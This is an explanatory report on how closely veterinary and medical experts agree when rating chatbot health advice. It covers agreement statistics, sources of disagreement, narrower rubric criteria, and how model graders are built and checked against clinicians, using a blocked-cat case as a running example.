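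In the other task, they rated from 1 to 5 how much harm a claim could do if it were wrong and a veterinarian acted on it. A drug dose gets a 5, because a wrong number directly injures the patient. A first-choice treatment gets a 4, an overall response rate a 3, the way a drug works a 2, and the name of a statistical test a 1. The guidelines gave several worked examples for each score, and the annotators had watched a video and done a pilot round. Alpha was still only 0.462 (0.451 in the paper's appendix), which means the annotators disagreed more than half as much as expected by chance.

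Claims are hard to score partly because their danger depends on the other claims in the list. In the guidelines' example, the claim that a study's highest tested dose was 8 mg/kg scores 1 by itself, because it is a detail of study design. If the list also includes the claim that no dose caused adverse effects, the score rises to 4, because a reader may conclude that any dose up to 8 mg/kg is safe. Two annotators with the same knowledge of pharmacology can therefore give different scores if only one of them notices the connection.

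Kartáč and colleagues also found that some annotators were consistently stricter than others. They fitted a statistical model that estimates each claim's underlying potential for harm and the thresholds at which each annotator moves from a 2 to a 3, from a 3 to a 4, and so on. These thresholds differed substantially between annotators. Each annotator was fairly consistent, though, so the disagreement came mostly from habit rather than carelessness. A few pairs of annotators, including those with one clear outlier, lowered the overall agreement figure. Seniority doesn't seem to be the main source of disagreement, because students and recent graduates generally agreed well with the practitioners.

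If each reviewer's strictness is stable, researchers can correct for it when they average scores, as Kartáč and colleagues do. But the correction doesn't determine how harmful a claim must be to count as "dangerous". Suppose a company withholds every unsupported claim with a harm score of 4 or more. It will withhold many more claims if its reviewer is a strict veterinarian who gives 4s where a colleague gives 3s, and statistics can't determine which veterinarian is right.

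### Ratings of whole AI answers

When veterinarians rate whole AI answers, the papers tend to put the scores first and say little about the agreement behind them.

Okur, Akçora and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the performance of large language models*, asked three chatbots for an anaesthetic protocol for each of 225 dog and cat cases from a Turkish university hospital. Two experienced veterinary anaesthesiologists rated the protocols on a four-point scale, and ChatGPT-5's were rated best. The researchers calculated a weighted kappa and an ICC for the two reviewers, but the abstract doesn't include either value or mention blinding.

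The chatbots also had to assign each animal an ASA class, the American Society of Anesthesiologists' grading of patients from 1 (healthy) to 5 (close to death). ChatGPT-5 was correct for 53.3% of the animals. Some of its other answers were probably errors, especially as the models often rated healthy animals as sicker than they were. But choosing between neighbouring classes takes judgement, so a second anaesthetist might have accepted some of the answers marked wrong. Estimating how many would require measuring how often two anaesthetists give the same animal the same class.

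Okur, Cengiz and colleagues (2026) describe blinding more clearly in *Performance of large language models versus clinicians and novices in veterinary theriogenology* (veterinary reproductive medicine). Two specialists, two novice veterinarians and two versions of ChatGPT-5 answered 15 written cases, and a blinded expert panel rated the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5. ChatGPT-5 Thinking got the highest ratings, followed by standard ChatGPT-5 and the specialists, then the novices. The abstract concludes that the models "approached" the specialists, although at least one was rated above them. It gives no agreement figure for the panel. With only 15 cases and one broad score, a ranking this close could depend on who sat on the panel. Neither of the two abstracts names a funder.

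*Evaluating AI-Based Veterinary Symptom-Assessment Chatbots* (Chawla, Alsadoon and colleagues, 2026) reports how far its experts agreed, but the figure is hard to use because equivalent diagnoses were counted inconsistently. Two experts diagnosed 13 invented cases written in an owner's words, and the paper counts full agreement on five and partial agreement on eight. It counts "urinary obstruction" and "feline urinary blockage" as full agreement, but "upper respiratory infection" and its abbreviation, "URI", as only partial. Another partial agreement, between "cardiac emergency" and "cardiac arrest suspected", could be a real clinical difference. Chawla and colleagues deliberately left out kappa because the experts had no fixed list of diagnoses to choose from. All differences were settled by discussion.

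These figures cover only the diagnoses. Urgency matters more to an owner, but the paper gives the expected urgency for a dog's skin allergy as "non-urgent" in one table and "moderate" in another. Still, both experts recognised a blockage in one of the 13 cases, a male cat that keeps going to the litter tray and passes a few drops. PetAiVet, the chatbot under test, also recognised it and told the owner to seek care immediately. However, it underestimated the urgency for a dog that had collapsed and was breathing heavily.

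The commercial interest is clearest in a test by the British company Vet-AI, which compared its own triage tool with Gemini 2.0 and ChatGPT 4.0 in April 2025. According to the news site VetSurgeon, three UK veterinarians did a blinded review of the replies to 48 simulated enquiries from owners. They judged Vet-AI's tool accurate in 81% of cases, Gemini in 69% and ChatGPT in 50%. They judged that the tools stopped the triage at the right point in 81%, 75% and 56% of cases, respectively. VetSurgeon's account of the company's announcement doesn't cover how well the three reviewers agreed or how they combined their verdicts.

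If each enquiry got one verdict, the difference between 81% and 75% is three enquiries. If the veterinarians had disagreed as often as the annotators in Kartáč and colleagues' yes/no task, they would have split on nine or ten of the 48, and how the company resolved those splits could account for the whole lead over Gemini on this measure. The lead over ChatGPT, 12 to 15 enquiries, is harder to explain that way. Both rival models are long out of date.

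Two familiar studies don't show how well veterinary reviewers agree. Kim and colleagues had only one veterinary expert check their reference answers, so they couldn't measure agreement between experts. The alpha above 0.7 in their paper measures agreement among the AI students who labelled the questions. Griot and Ward had 43 veterinarians rate the same four answers, which would be a good basis for measuring agreement, but they compare the average ratings of groups instead.

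### What divides veterinarians in particular

The causes of disagreement supported by data are vague timing, unclear cut-offs, overlooked sentences, hard-to-see features and differences in strictness, all of which would make physicians disagree too. Evangelista and Steagall also found that women gave higher pain scores than men, but only four of their twenty raters were men. None of the studies above tested causes specific to veterinary practice, so these are only plausible explanations.

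Veterinary reviewers may disagree partly because the questions cover so many species. Those in Kartáč and colleagues' set are about dogs, cats, horses, cattle, goats and birds, and one is about the dose of anaesthetic gas for mules. A reviewer who mostly treats dogs has to judge the mule answer by analogy, which can be dangerous. Paracetamol, for example, can kill a cat at doses that a dog would tolerate. Breeds can also differ in their sensitivity to drugs, and an owner's question may not mention the breed.

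Drug licences can also lead reviewers to disagree. Veterinarians often prescribe off-label, meaning for a species, disease or dose that the licence doesn't cover, because many useful drugs have no licence for the animal they are treating. The same question set includes questions about semaglutide for overweight cats and trazodone for anxious pregnant dogs, both of which are human medicines. A reviewer who keeps to the label could mark an off-label dose as unsafe, while a colleague who has used it for years considers it normal. Licences also vary between countries. The 18 annotators worked or studied in seven countries, so Kartáč and colleagues could have tested whether this affects agreement, but they compare students with practitioners and don't compare countries.

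Where reviewers work may also affect their ratings. Many of the experts in these studies work at universities and referral hospitals, and the equipment and staff available there shape what they consider adequate. An anaesthetic protocol that requires continuous blood pressure monitoring may look sufficient to a specialist but useless to a general practitioner who can't provide it. Recommendations for treating blocked cats are known to vary, but none of these studies measured how much such differences affect ratings of advice.

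Reviewers may also disagree about how a reply should handle cost. Suppose the owner of the straining cat adds that he can spend £200. One veterinarian may want the reply to insist on an emergency hospital and leave the bill for later. Another may find that reply unsafe, because an owner who can't afford the only option offered may stay at home. That veterinarian would give a better score to a reply that also mentions charities and cheaper treatment.

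Euthanasia makes it unclear how to rank outcomes by harm. A rubric for human medicine can usually treat the patient's death as the worst outcome, but a cat whose owner can't pay for treatment may suffer less if a veterinarian euthanizes it. If a reply mentions euthanasia early, one reviewer could see it as honest, while another could think it talks the owner out of saving a treatable animal. The harm scale in *VetScore* has "direct patient harm" at the top and no example that involves euthanasia.

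Reviewers could settle disputes about species, doses and licences by looking up the answer, but two veterinarians can agree on every fact and still want different advice about money or euthanasia. A fairly cheap experiment could separate these causes of disagreement. Researchers would show the same answers to two groups of veterinarians, tell only one group the owner's budget or country, and see whether that group's ratings move closer together.

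### From structured tasks to free text

None of the figures above can be used to estimate how well veterinary raters agree on the safety of a chatbot's reply. The kappa of 0.80 and the ICC of 0.86 show that they can agree when told exactly what to look for. The alpha of 0.462 for potential harm is more relevant, but it comes from claims written for veterinarians, and the raters had to assume that each claim was wrong, so they didn't have to find the error themselves.

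The raters also didn't have to notice omissions, which Kartáč and colleagues acknowledge their method doesn't address. Raters could score every claim in the reply about the straining cat with perfect consistency without ever considering that it failed to mention the blockage.

Like kappa, alpha drops when unsafe answers are rare. The annotators had an alpha of 0.623 on whether excerpts supported a claim, in a set where nearly half of the claims were unsupported. If they made mistakes independently and equally often in both directions, each of them was right about 89% of the time. With the same accuracy, their alpha would have been about 0.24 if only 5% of the claims had been unsupported.

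Reviewers could also agree more on free text than these figures suggest. A reply that tells the owner of a collapsed dog to wait until Monday is easier to judge than a cat's whiskers. Average agreement across a set of answers will depend on how many are that clear.

In a study from human medicine, one kind of agreement revealed little about another, even for the same answers. *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses* reports reviewers' ratings of 110 chatbot answers to patients' questions about vascular surgery and the care around operations. The ICC was 0.940 on DISCERN, an established questionnaire for rating the quality of health information. The reviewers gave identical ratings of clinical risk severity to all but two answers (98.2% agreement), but weighted kappa was 0.491. Its confidence interval runs from −0.019 to 1.000, so agreement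 on risk could be anywhere from no better than chance to perfect.

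## Why expert reviewers disagree and what a better rubric changes

Two reviewers may disagree about an answer because one is stricter, the criterion is vague or the answer is hard to judge. The best data for separating these causes come from human medicine. OpenAI had physicians grade chatbot answers for HealthBench, its test of health advice, partly to check a model grader against the physicians' grades. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) uses these grades to trace where disagreement comes from.

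The dataset contains 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation and a chatbot's answer, then marked one of 34 criteria as met or not met. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time. They disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. Exactly two physicians graded 94.1% of cases, so a disagreement usually means that one marked the criterion as met and the other did not.

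### Physicians, criteria and what is left over

Borgohain and Mariathas counted each "met" as 1 and each "not met" as 0. They then fitted a statistical model to estimate how much of the variation in labels arises because some physicians are stricter than others, and how much because some criteria are harder to meet. The residual is the remaining variation.

| Source of variation in the labels | Variance | Share |
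|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Residual | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

Taking the square roots of these variances shows that physicians' pass rates typically differ from the average by about 7 percentage points, and criteria's pass rates by about 17. Differences in physicians' strictness therefore explain very little of the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual physicians, disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Physicians disagreed no less within their own specialty, but this test was weak because the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had graded.

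The 15.8% for the criterion describes how often answers meet it, not how often physicians disagree about it. The criterion explains only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Most of that variation is unpredictable whatever the cause, because nearly every case is a single yes or no. Even a share of 3.9%, one of the published estimates, means that disagreement rates typically differ by about 8 percentage points from one criterion to another. Among the seven groups of criteria, disagreement ranged from 19.2% for hedging (expressing uncertainty) to 30.0% for asking the patient for more context. It was 25.8% for emergency referral, the closest match to the straining cat.

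Borgohain and Mariathas overestimate the noise in the physicians' judgement by attributing the whole 81.8% residual to it. Their model has no term for the individual case, so the residual also includes real differences between answers. For example, some answers tell the patient to call an ambulance and others don't, so physicians who agree perfectly about which answers do will still give a mixture of 1s and 0s.

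The published figures allow a rough split of the residual variance. Two physicians grading the same case disagree about 22% of the time. For yes/no labels, the variance among physicians within a case is half that rate, 0.11, or 61% of the total variance. Subtracting the 2.4% for strictness leaves about 58%. The other 23 or so percentage points of the residual are probably differences between answers that the physicians agreed on. Agreement corrected for chance with Fleiss' formula is about 0.38.

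Two graders per case are enough to estimate how often physicians disagree on average, but hardly enough to tell which cases are contested. If 80% of physicians would mark a criterion as met, two chosen at random will agree 68% of the time, and when they do, the case will look settled. If they disagree, nobody can tell from their two grades which of them is in the minority.

### Middling answers and missing facts

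Physicians disagreed most about answers of middling quality. Borgohain and Mariathas used the average pass rate as a rough measure of quality. Where it was above 94%, physicians split on only 1.9% of cases, compared with 38.5% where it was below 50%. In the curve they fitted, disagreement falls again for very bad answers. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since a pass rate near 50% requires mixed marks, but a smaller effect remained when they left each case out of its own quality score. The reply about the straining cat is middling because it recommends a vet, but too late.

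In a separate exercise, physicians had tagged some of the questions by the kind of uncertainty they contained. Graders also disagreed more often when context was missing or the wording was ambiguous: on 28.0% of cases, against 13.2% where there was no uncertainty, with 2.55 times the odds of disagreement. Where the only uncertainty was medical, meaning that the evidence itself doesn't settle the question, they disagreed on 13.4%, about the same as with no uncertainty.

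This is surprising, since one would expect physicians to disagree most where medicine is unsettled. The grading criteria may explain part of it. When a question has no settled answer, the criterion may be whether the chatbot admits the uncertainty, and physicians disagreed least on hedging criteria. Questions with missing context may more often come with criteria about asking for it, and physicians disagreed most on those. The comparison doesn't seem to hold the criterion constant, so the 2.55 can't be read as the effect of adding the missing facts.

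A second set of tags supports the same conclusion. Physicians disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the question lacked enough context and 25.8% where it had enough.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, in their 2021 book *Noise*, use that word for unwanted variation between judgements that should be the same. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article that applies the book to radiation oncology, separates noise from bias, which is error in one direction. The average squared error is bias² + noise², and the noise divides further:

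noise² = level noise² + pattern noise²

Level noise is a consistent difference in strictness between reviewers. Pattern noise is a difference in how they respond to particular cases. The book treats occasion noise, which comes from passing causes such as tiredness, as a part of pattern noise, but it helps to list it separately because the remedy is different. The veterinary examples here are invented:

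| Noise | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Level | A vet scores nearly every reply one point lower than her colleagues do | Correct her scores, retrain her or replace her |
| Pattern | A vet is strict about urinary problems and lenient about skin problems, and a colleague is the reverse | Add reviewers or agree on a rule |
| Occasion | A vet passes a reply on Friday evening that she would flag on Monday | Have her rate some replies again, or add reviewers |

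Level noise, the difference between raters' average scores, is the easiest kind to fix. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored chatbots' replies over 449 days of conversation. On the main outcome, one rater's average was 2.47, while the other three averaged between 2.09 and 2.21. Weighted kappa was about 0.69 for pairs that included this rater and 0.91 to 0.95 for the other pairs. Taking the median of the four scores removed most of this rater's effect.

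In *VetScore*, which used a five-point harm scale, habitual strictness was also the main source of disagreement among the veterinary annotators, but it accounts for only 2.4% of the disagreement in HealthBench. The grading format may explain the difference, because a strict physician who would give a 3 instead of a 4 can't express that when the only options are "met" and "not met".

Replacing a reviewer does little to reduce pattern noise, because the new reviewer has a different pattern. Adding reviewers and averaging their scores does reduce it. If one HealthBench physician has a reliability of 0.38, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.55 for the average of two and 0.75 for the average of five. However, adding reviewers is expensive and does not reduce a bias that they all share.

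Nobody knows how much of HealthBench's noise is occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. It could be a lot. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. They suggest that occasion noise makes up perhaps 20% to 40% of the residual, but this is a guess. Having each physician grade 50 cases twice would be a cheap way to measure it.

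### Agreement differs from one dimension to the next

A single reliability figure for a whole rubric can hide large differences between its parts. In *CDTD-Agent* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 30 senior clinicians used a five-point scale to rate six care plans for one patient with complicated type 2 diabetes. The plans covered both Western and traditional Chinese medicine. One came from the researchers' own AI system, three from general chatbots and two from physicians. The single-rater ICC was 0.771 for the appropriateness of the Western medicine treatment, but only 0.045 for whether the diagnosis was consistent with medical knowledge.

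The intraclass correlation (ICC) was lower for diagnosis than for Western treatment mainly because the six plans' diagnoses got similar scores. The plans' average scores ranged from 3.70 to 4.33 for diagnosis and from 1.37 to 4.07 for Western treatment. Judging by the published means and standard deviations, the variance among raters' scores for the same plan was about one and a half times as large for diagnosis as for treatment, but the variance between plans was less than one-fortieth as large. If the diagnoses had differed in quality as much as the treatments did, the same disagreement among raters would have given an ICC of about 0.7. For safety, the ICC calculated from the published figures is about 0.41.

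The 30 experts agreed closely on treatment, but they gave the lowest score to Doubao, a Chinese chatbot that did better than GPT-4o on a later checklist. Two clinicians checked the chatbots' plans against eight areas, such as thyroid problems and liver function, and found that Doubao covered five adequately and GPT-4o none. Doubao's weak plan for blood sugar may have outweighed everything else for the experts, but Zhang and colleagues didn't collect their reasons.

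Other studies of human medicine suggest that agreement depends as much on what reviewers are asked to judge as on the topic. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated an emergency triage tool on a six-point scale. They gave identical scores for medical jargon 90% of the time, but for the safety of the triage advice only 37.5% of the time. Their safety scores were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, but even a one-point difference matters if it separates safe advice from unsafe advice.

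Experts seem to agree more when they classify an answer than when they choose a point on a scale of quality. In *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning*, two raters had a kappa of 0.980 for triage classification across 360 answers to written cases. *Evaluating a Guideline-Integrated Clinical Interaction Framework* tested dietary advice for people with recurrent kidney stones, and agreement on a yes/no safety item reached 0.944. Physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) agreed fairly well on whether answers were correct (average kappa 0.555 to 0.656 for the five models tested), but poorly on how difficult the questions were (alpha 0.208).

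### Yes/no questions instead of five-point scales

Google researchers tested that idea by breaking broad criteria with multi-point scales into many narrow yes/no questions about answers on diabetes, heart disease and obesity (Metwally and McDuff, 2025, *A scalable framework for evaluating health language models*). Raters agreed with each other significantly more, as measured by ICC, when they used the yes/no questions.

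The full list took human raters too long, so the team had Gemini, Google's language model, remove the questions irrelevant to each answer. The shorter list cut rating time by more than half and was faster to use than the original scales, while agreement stayed high.

The team also tested whether the rubrics could detect a worse answer. For 141 people with metabolic conditions, a model answered health questions once with their full data and once without key measurements and with an instruction not to use personal data. An automated grader scored both answers. The yes/no scores fell consistently when the data were missing, while the five-point scores changed less and inconsistently.

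This is good evidence that narrow questions pick up missing personal data, but the test didn't involve dangerous advice. Some of the gain in agreement may also come from adding up many answers, which makes the total more stable, just as averaging several raters does. The filter is also a risk for safety ratings. Gemini's decisions about which questions were relevant had an accuracy of 0.77 against the majority view of three medical experts. In the cat example, neither the owner nor the chatbot mentions a blockage, so a filter that reads only their two messages could drop the question about it.

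HealthBench shows that a yes/no format isn't enough to make reviewers agree. Its physicians had only two options, yet their agreement was just 0.38 after correction for chance. A criterion such as "responds appropriately to an emergency" is still vague when the answer must be yes or no. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the HealthBench criteria, and the models classified about 70% as normative, or requiring a value judgement. Criteria with more normative language also produced more disagreement, although the effect was small.

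Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that better rubrics alone "will not move the ceiling" on agreement. Their data can't establish that, because they compared 34 existing criteria with one another. Testing the effect of rewriting would require physicians to grade the same answers under both the old and the new wording.

### Examples, training and fuller information

*The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a review of health studies, recommends defining every score level and giving example answers. Raters in some of the reviewed studies had interpreted the same criterion differently or couldn't tell adjacent scores apart. The advice is sensible, but the veterinary evidence is discouraging, because the *VetScore* annotators had both examples and training and still often disagreed about harm.

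Two studies of mental-health chatbots both used trained raters but found very different levels of agreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) gave clinicians a form with 30 defined items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations, and the researchers checked agreement while the rating was under way. Agreement between the clinicians, measured by alpha, was 0.77.

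In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 answers on eight five-point scales. Each point on the scales had a detailed description, and the psychiatrists had discussed practice ratings in a 90-minute session. Single-rater ICCs were between 0.087 and 0.295.

The defined items probably account for some of that gap. But Bentley and colleagues' six raters all worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test, while Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different backgrounds. The two studies also measured agreement differently. In *Feasibility of a multi-metric framework for evaluating patient-facing AI communication*, two dental specialists reached kappas of 0.78 to 0.85 after practising on 20 answers. Training may well help, but none of the three studies had an untrained comparison group,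 so they can't show by how much.

Even Bentley and colleagues' clinicians disagreed roughly a quarter of the time. Their most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm", the two ends of the scale. The scoring rule makes this likely because the worst item determines the rating, so a single harmful behaviour that one clinician ticks and another overlooks can move the rating from best to worst.

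The HealthBench results support including more information in the owner's message to reduce disagreement, but this needs care. Real owners often leave out important facts, and a good chatbot should ask for them. Adding "he has passed no normal urine since yesterday" would make the reviewers agree more, but it would also make the chatbot's task easier.

A better option is to leave the message unchanged and tell the reviewers what to assume. A psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study explained why this matters: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Reviewers of the cat reply could get a note with the cat's sex and age, the distance to the nearest open clinic, and an instruction to assume that a blockage hasn't been ruled out.

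### Rewriting a criterion for the blocked cat

Suppose a rubric contains the item "Gives safe and appropriate advice about seeing a vet". The reply about the straining cat could pass, since it does recommend a vet visit. These three criteria leave less room for that:

| Criterion | Met | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the owner to take the cat to a vet or emergency clinic immediately | "Take him to a vet now, even if it's night" | "See a vet if he's no better in two days" |
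| Says that the cat may have a blocked urethra and could die of it | "He may be unable to pee, which can kill him" | "This could be a urinary problem" |
| Doesn't suggest trying anything else before the visit | Diet advice for after treatment | "Give him more water and see if it helps" |

The original reply fails all three. A developer can also see what to fix, which a score of 2 out of 5 for safety wouldn't show.

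A rubric's example phrases matter as much as its criteria, because reviewers will disagree about whether "today" in a reply satisfies a criterion that requires "immediately". "Today" may be soon enough for a cat whose owner writes at eight in the morning, but its meaning is unclear if the owner writes at eight in the evening. The rubric's author has to decide when "today" is acceptable before the rating starts.

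These criteria fit only this message. If the owner had written about a female cat, or a male that had just passed a normal amount of urine, a sensible answer could lose marks under the first criterion. A test with 2,000 questions therefore needs a great many criteria, and someone with clinical knowledge has to write or check each one. Nobody seems to have tested whether veterinarians agree more when they grade with a list like this one.

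A clinician could object that narrow criteria raise agreement by leaving out clinical judgement. Reviewers will agree on whether the word "urethra" appears, but an experienced vet notices dangers that the criteria don't cover. In Cai and colleagues' urology study, two chatbots referred a man with a trapped foreskin but also told him how to treat it by hand. Criteria that required only the referral would have passed both. Metwally and McDuff concede that the nuance of a five-point rating can sometimes be useful.

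Narrow criteria can miss dangers that nobody foresaw, as the objection says, but they still depend on clinical judgement. Deciding that a straining male cat needs a vet immediately takes such judgement, and several veterinarians can debate that decision openly once instead of each making it privately for every answer. To catch unforeseen dangers, the rubric can end by asking, "Does the reply contain anything else that could injure the cat or delay treatment?" Reviewers will agree less often on this question, so their agreement on it should be reported separately.

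### Error to remove or information to report

Researchers differ on what to do about the disagreement that remains. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein want to reduce it. In Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of their book, pattern noise reflects people's values and tastes, which are welcome elsewhere but a liability where others expect consistent judgements. A pet owner can reasonably expect consistency, since whether a dangerous reply reaches him shouldn't depend on which vet reviewed it.

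Jafari and colleagues argue the opposite for mental health. Their experts agreed least on whether an answer set proper boundaries. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2, and explained in interviews that only answers with an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI deserved a high score. Another was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Of the answers that the second psychiatrist rated 4, the first rated 96% a 2. Averaging those two scores gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment. Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and reporting the ratings separately for each approach.

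They also conclude that better measurement can't resolve such disagreements, but their own example suggests that it can resolve part of this one. Both psychiatrists would probably agree almost every time on the yes/no questions "Does the answer say that it comes from an AI?" and "Does it suggest professional help?" The psychiatrists would still disagree about how much each question should count, but that dispute is much clearer than one between a score of 4 and a score of 2.

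Some of their disagreement may come from the rubric. In the methods section, 5 is the best score on every scale, but in the results, higher scores on the two harm scales mean more harm. The strict psychiatrist averaged more than 4.7 on both harm scales, which would mean the answers were nearly harmless by the first description and very dangerous by the second.

Disagreement can also help researchers find bad criteria. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes doing this with a checklist for rating research papers. The researchers compare a human's answers with those of several language models, revise the checklist and compare again.

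Whether to remove or report a disagreement should depend on what it is about. One of the psychiatrists told Jafari and colleagues that "there's no blood test for a good response". The straining cat has something close to one, because a vet can examine him to find out whether he is blocked. If two reviewers disagree on whether the reply told the owner to go to a vet immediately, one of them has misread it or the criterion is unclear, and either problem can be fixed. If they disagree on whether the reply should have mentioned euthanasia to an owner with £200, both may have understood everything, and a published score should show the disagreement.

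## How a model grader works and how closely it matches clinicians

A model grader usually sends a language model a separate request for each criterion in a rubric. A formula then turns the results into the published score. All the studies in this section come from human medicine.

### One grading call

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this procedure on 2,500 Chinese medical cases, each with 30 yes/no criteria. The grader judges each criterion separately, with the case and the chatbot's answer in front of it. It returns "true" or "false" and a short reason, in a fixed format that a program can read.

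For the straining cat, one call would go like this:

1. The program sends the grader its instructions, the owner's message, the chatbot's reply and the criterion "Tells the owner to have the cat seen today".
2. The grader compares the criterion with the nearest passage in the reply, which recommends a vet visit if nothing improves in two days.
3. It returns "not met", with a sentence explaining that two days is too late.
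4. The program stores the result and sends the next criterion.

Grading eleven chatbots on all 2,500 cases takes 825,000 such calls.

Small technical choices can affect the result. If the grader's output is unreadable, Zheng and colleagues count the criterion as not met. This is cautious for their rubrics, which only reward good content, but in a rubric with penalties it would let a dangerous answer go unpenalized.

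Researchers also tend to turn down the model's randomness so that the same answer gets the same grade each time. Repeatable grades can still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a study in which two small graders gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with those of a human panel.

### From criteria to a score

Yan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LiveMedBench*, give each criterion a weight between −10 and 10, with the extremes for details that could cost a life. The score for an answer is

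score = sum of the weights of all "met" criteria / sum of all positive weights

and a negative result counts as 0. Under the invented rubric for the cat, the reply earned −4 out of 26, so it would get 0. If it had also recommended a human painkiller that is poisonous to cats, it would still get 0. The formula can't rank dangerous answers by how dangerous they are.

A few wrong calls can change the score a lot. Suppose the grader counts "a vet visit if nothing improves in two days" as telling the owner to have the cat seen today. The reply gains 10 points and scores 6/26, or 23%. If the grader also misses the advice to wait, the 8-point penalty isn't applied and the reply scores 14/26, or 54%.

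Zhao, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *PanCanBench*, calculate scores similarly for answers to 282 questions that patients and caregivers sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. *ClinConsensus* does not weight its criteria but sets a threshold. An answer scores zero if it meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria, and otherwise earns 1/21 of the full score for the tenth and for each one after that.

The threshold of 10 is based on answers that physicians wrote to 285 of the cases. Other physicians found that these answers met 10.19 criteria on average, about a third of the list, whereas the chatbots met 40% to 52% of the criteria on the full set. A physician who writes three correct sentences leaves most of a 30-item list unticked, so these figures don't establish that chatbots are safer than physicians. Zheng and colleagues say that the threshold isn't a safety threshold and that weighting the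 criteria equally doesn't reflect how severe an error is.

*Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that is closer to what safety requires. In each session of its test, PhysAssistBench, an assistant has to answer a physician's requests over four turns, using a patient and a health record. A turn's score is the share of its criteria that the answer meets. A session passes only if all four turns reach a threshold such as 0.75, so three good turns can't make up for a bad one.

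### One overall score, a reference answer or a direct comparison

A grader can also give the whole answer one score, which needs a single call and no rubric. Yan and colleagues tested both this method and grading by criterion on 50 cases. The criterion-based scores correlated with the physicians' scores at 0.54, while the overall scores correlated at 0.26 and tended to be too high. According to the paper, the overall grader favoured long answers and failed to penalise some serious errors, such as missed contraindications.

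This supports grading by criterion, but less strongly than it seems from the two numbers alone. With 50 cases, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.31 to 0.71 and from −0.02 to 0.50. The physicians also graded against the same criteria as the criterion grader. If their case scores came from those criteria too, the overall grader was at a disadvantage because it wasn't given the rubric behind the scores it had to match.

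A grader that has a reference answer or checklist needs less medical knowledge of its own. *MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots give less information to people who write in a less educated way. The grader, GPT-5.4-mini, had a checklist of the medical content each answer should contain. On 230 answers, the weighted kappa between its scores and human scores was 0.822 for completeness, 0.772 for whether the answer gave usable next steps, and 0.785 for oversimplification.

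Those are good results, but the questions were deliberately low-risk and excluded emergencies. The researchers also left checking factual accuracy to two medically trained people, because it requires medical knowledge. These two found no errors in the 230 answers, so the sample couldn't have shown whether the grader would detect one.

In a fourth method, the grader sees two answers and chooses the better one. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists compared answers to real questions from clinical practice, and language models then did the same comparisons without a rubric. The models generally agreed with the specialists on which tool was best but ranked the others differently. The correlation with the specialists averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. The models also reported larger differences between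 the tools than the specialists did. Choosing the better of two answers also doesn't establish that it is safe, since both may be dangerous.

### The usual check against clinicians

To validate a grader, researchers normally have it grade a sample of answers that clinicians have also graded. They then compare the grader's agreement with the clinicians to the clinicians' agreement with each other. If the two levels of agreement are about equal, the researchers usually conclude that the grader can be used in place of a clinician.

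| Test | Grader | Sample | Grader and clinicians | Clinicians with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (2025) | GPT-4.1 | Answers graded on 34 criteria | Macro F1 0.709 | About 0.69 (estimate) |
| *ClinConsensus* (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 82,500 decisions | Macro F1 0.759 | 0.772 |
| *ClinConsensus* (2026) | Qwen3-8B | Same decisions | Macro F1 0.777 | 0.772 |
| *ClinConsensus* (2026) | Qwen3-8B trained on physicians' grades | Same decisions | Macro F1 0.826 | 0.772 |
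| *LiveMedBench* (2026) | GPT-4.1 | 292 criteria, 50 cases | Macro F1 0.76 | 0.89 |
| *PanCanBench* (2026) | GPT-5 | 424 criteria, 40 questions | Kappa 0.528 | 0.518 |

Borgohain and Mariathas cite the 0.709 for HealthBench in their paper on disagreement between physicians. The 0.69 beside it is an estimate based on two of their figures, a pass rate of 77% and a disagreement rate of about 22% between two physicians. If both physicians used "met" equally often, F1 would be about 0.86 for "met" and 0.52 for "not met", which average 0.69.

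By the usual standard, the graders in five of the six rows match the clinicians or nearly do, and only *LiveMedBench*'s falls clearly short. But GPT-4.1 in *LiveMedBench* and GPT-5.1 in *ClinConsensus* have nearly the same macro F1. GPT-4.1 looks weak and GPT-5.1 looks as good as a physician because the two physicians in *LiveMedBench* agreed with each other much more than those in *ClinConsensus* did. A team could therefore make its grader look better by recruiting less careful clinicians or writing vaguer criteria.

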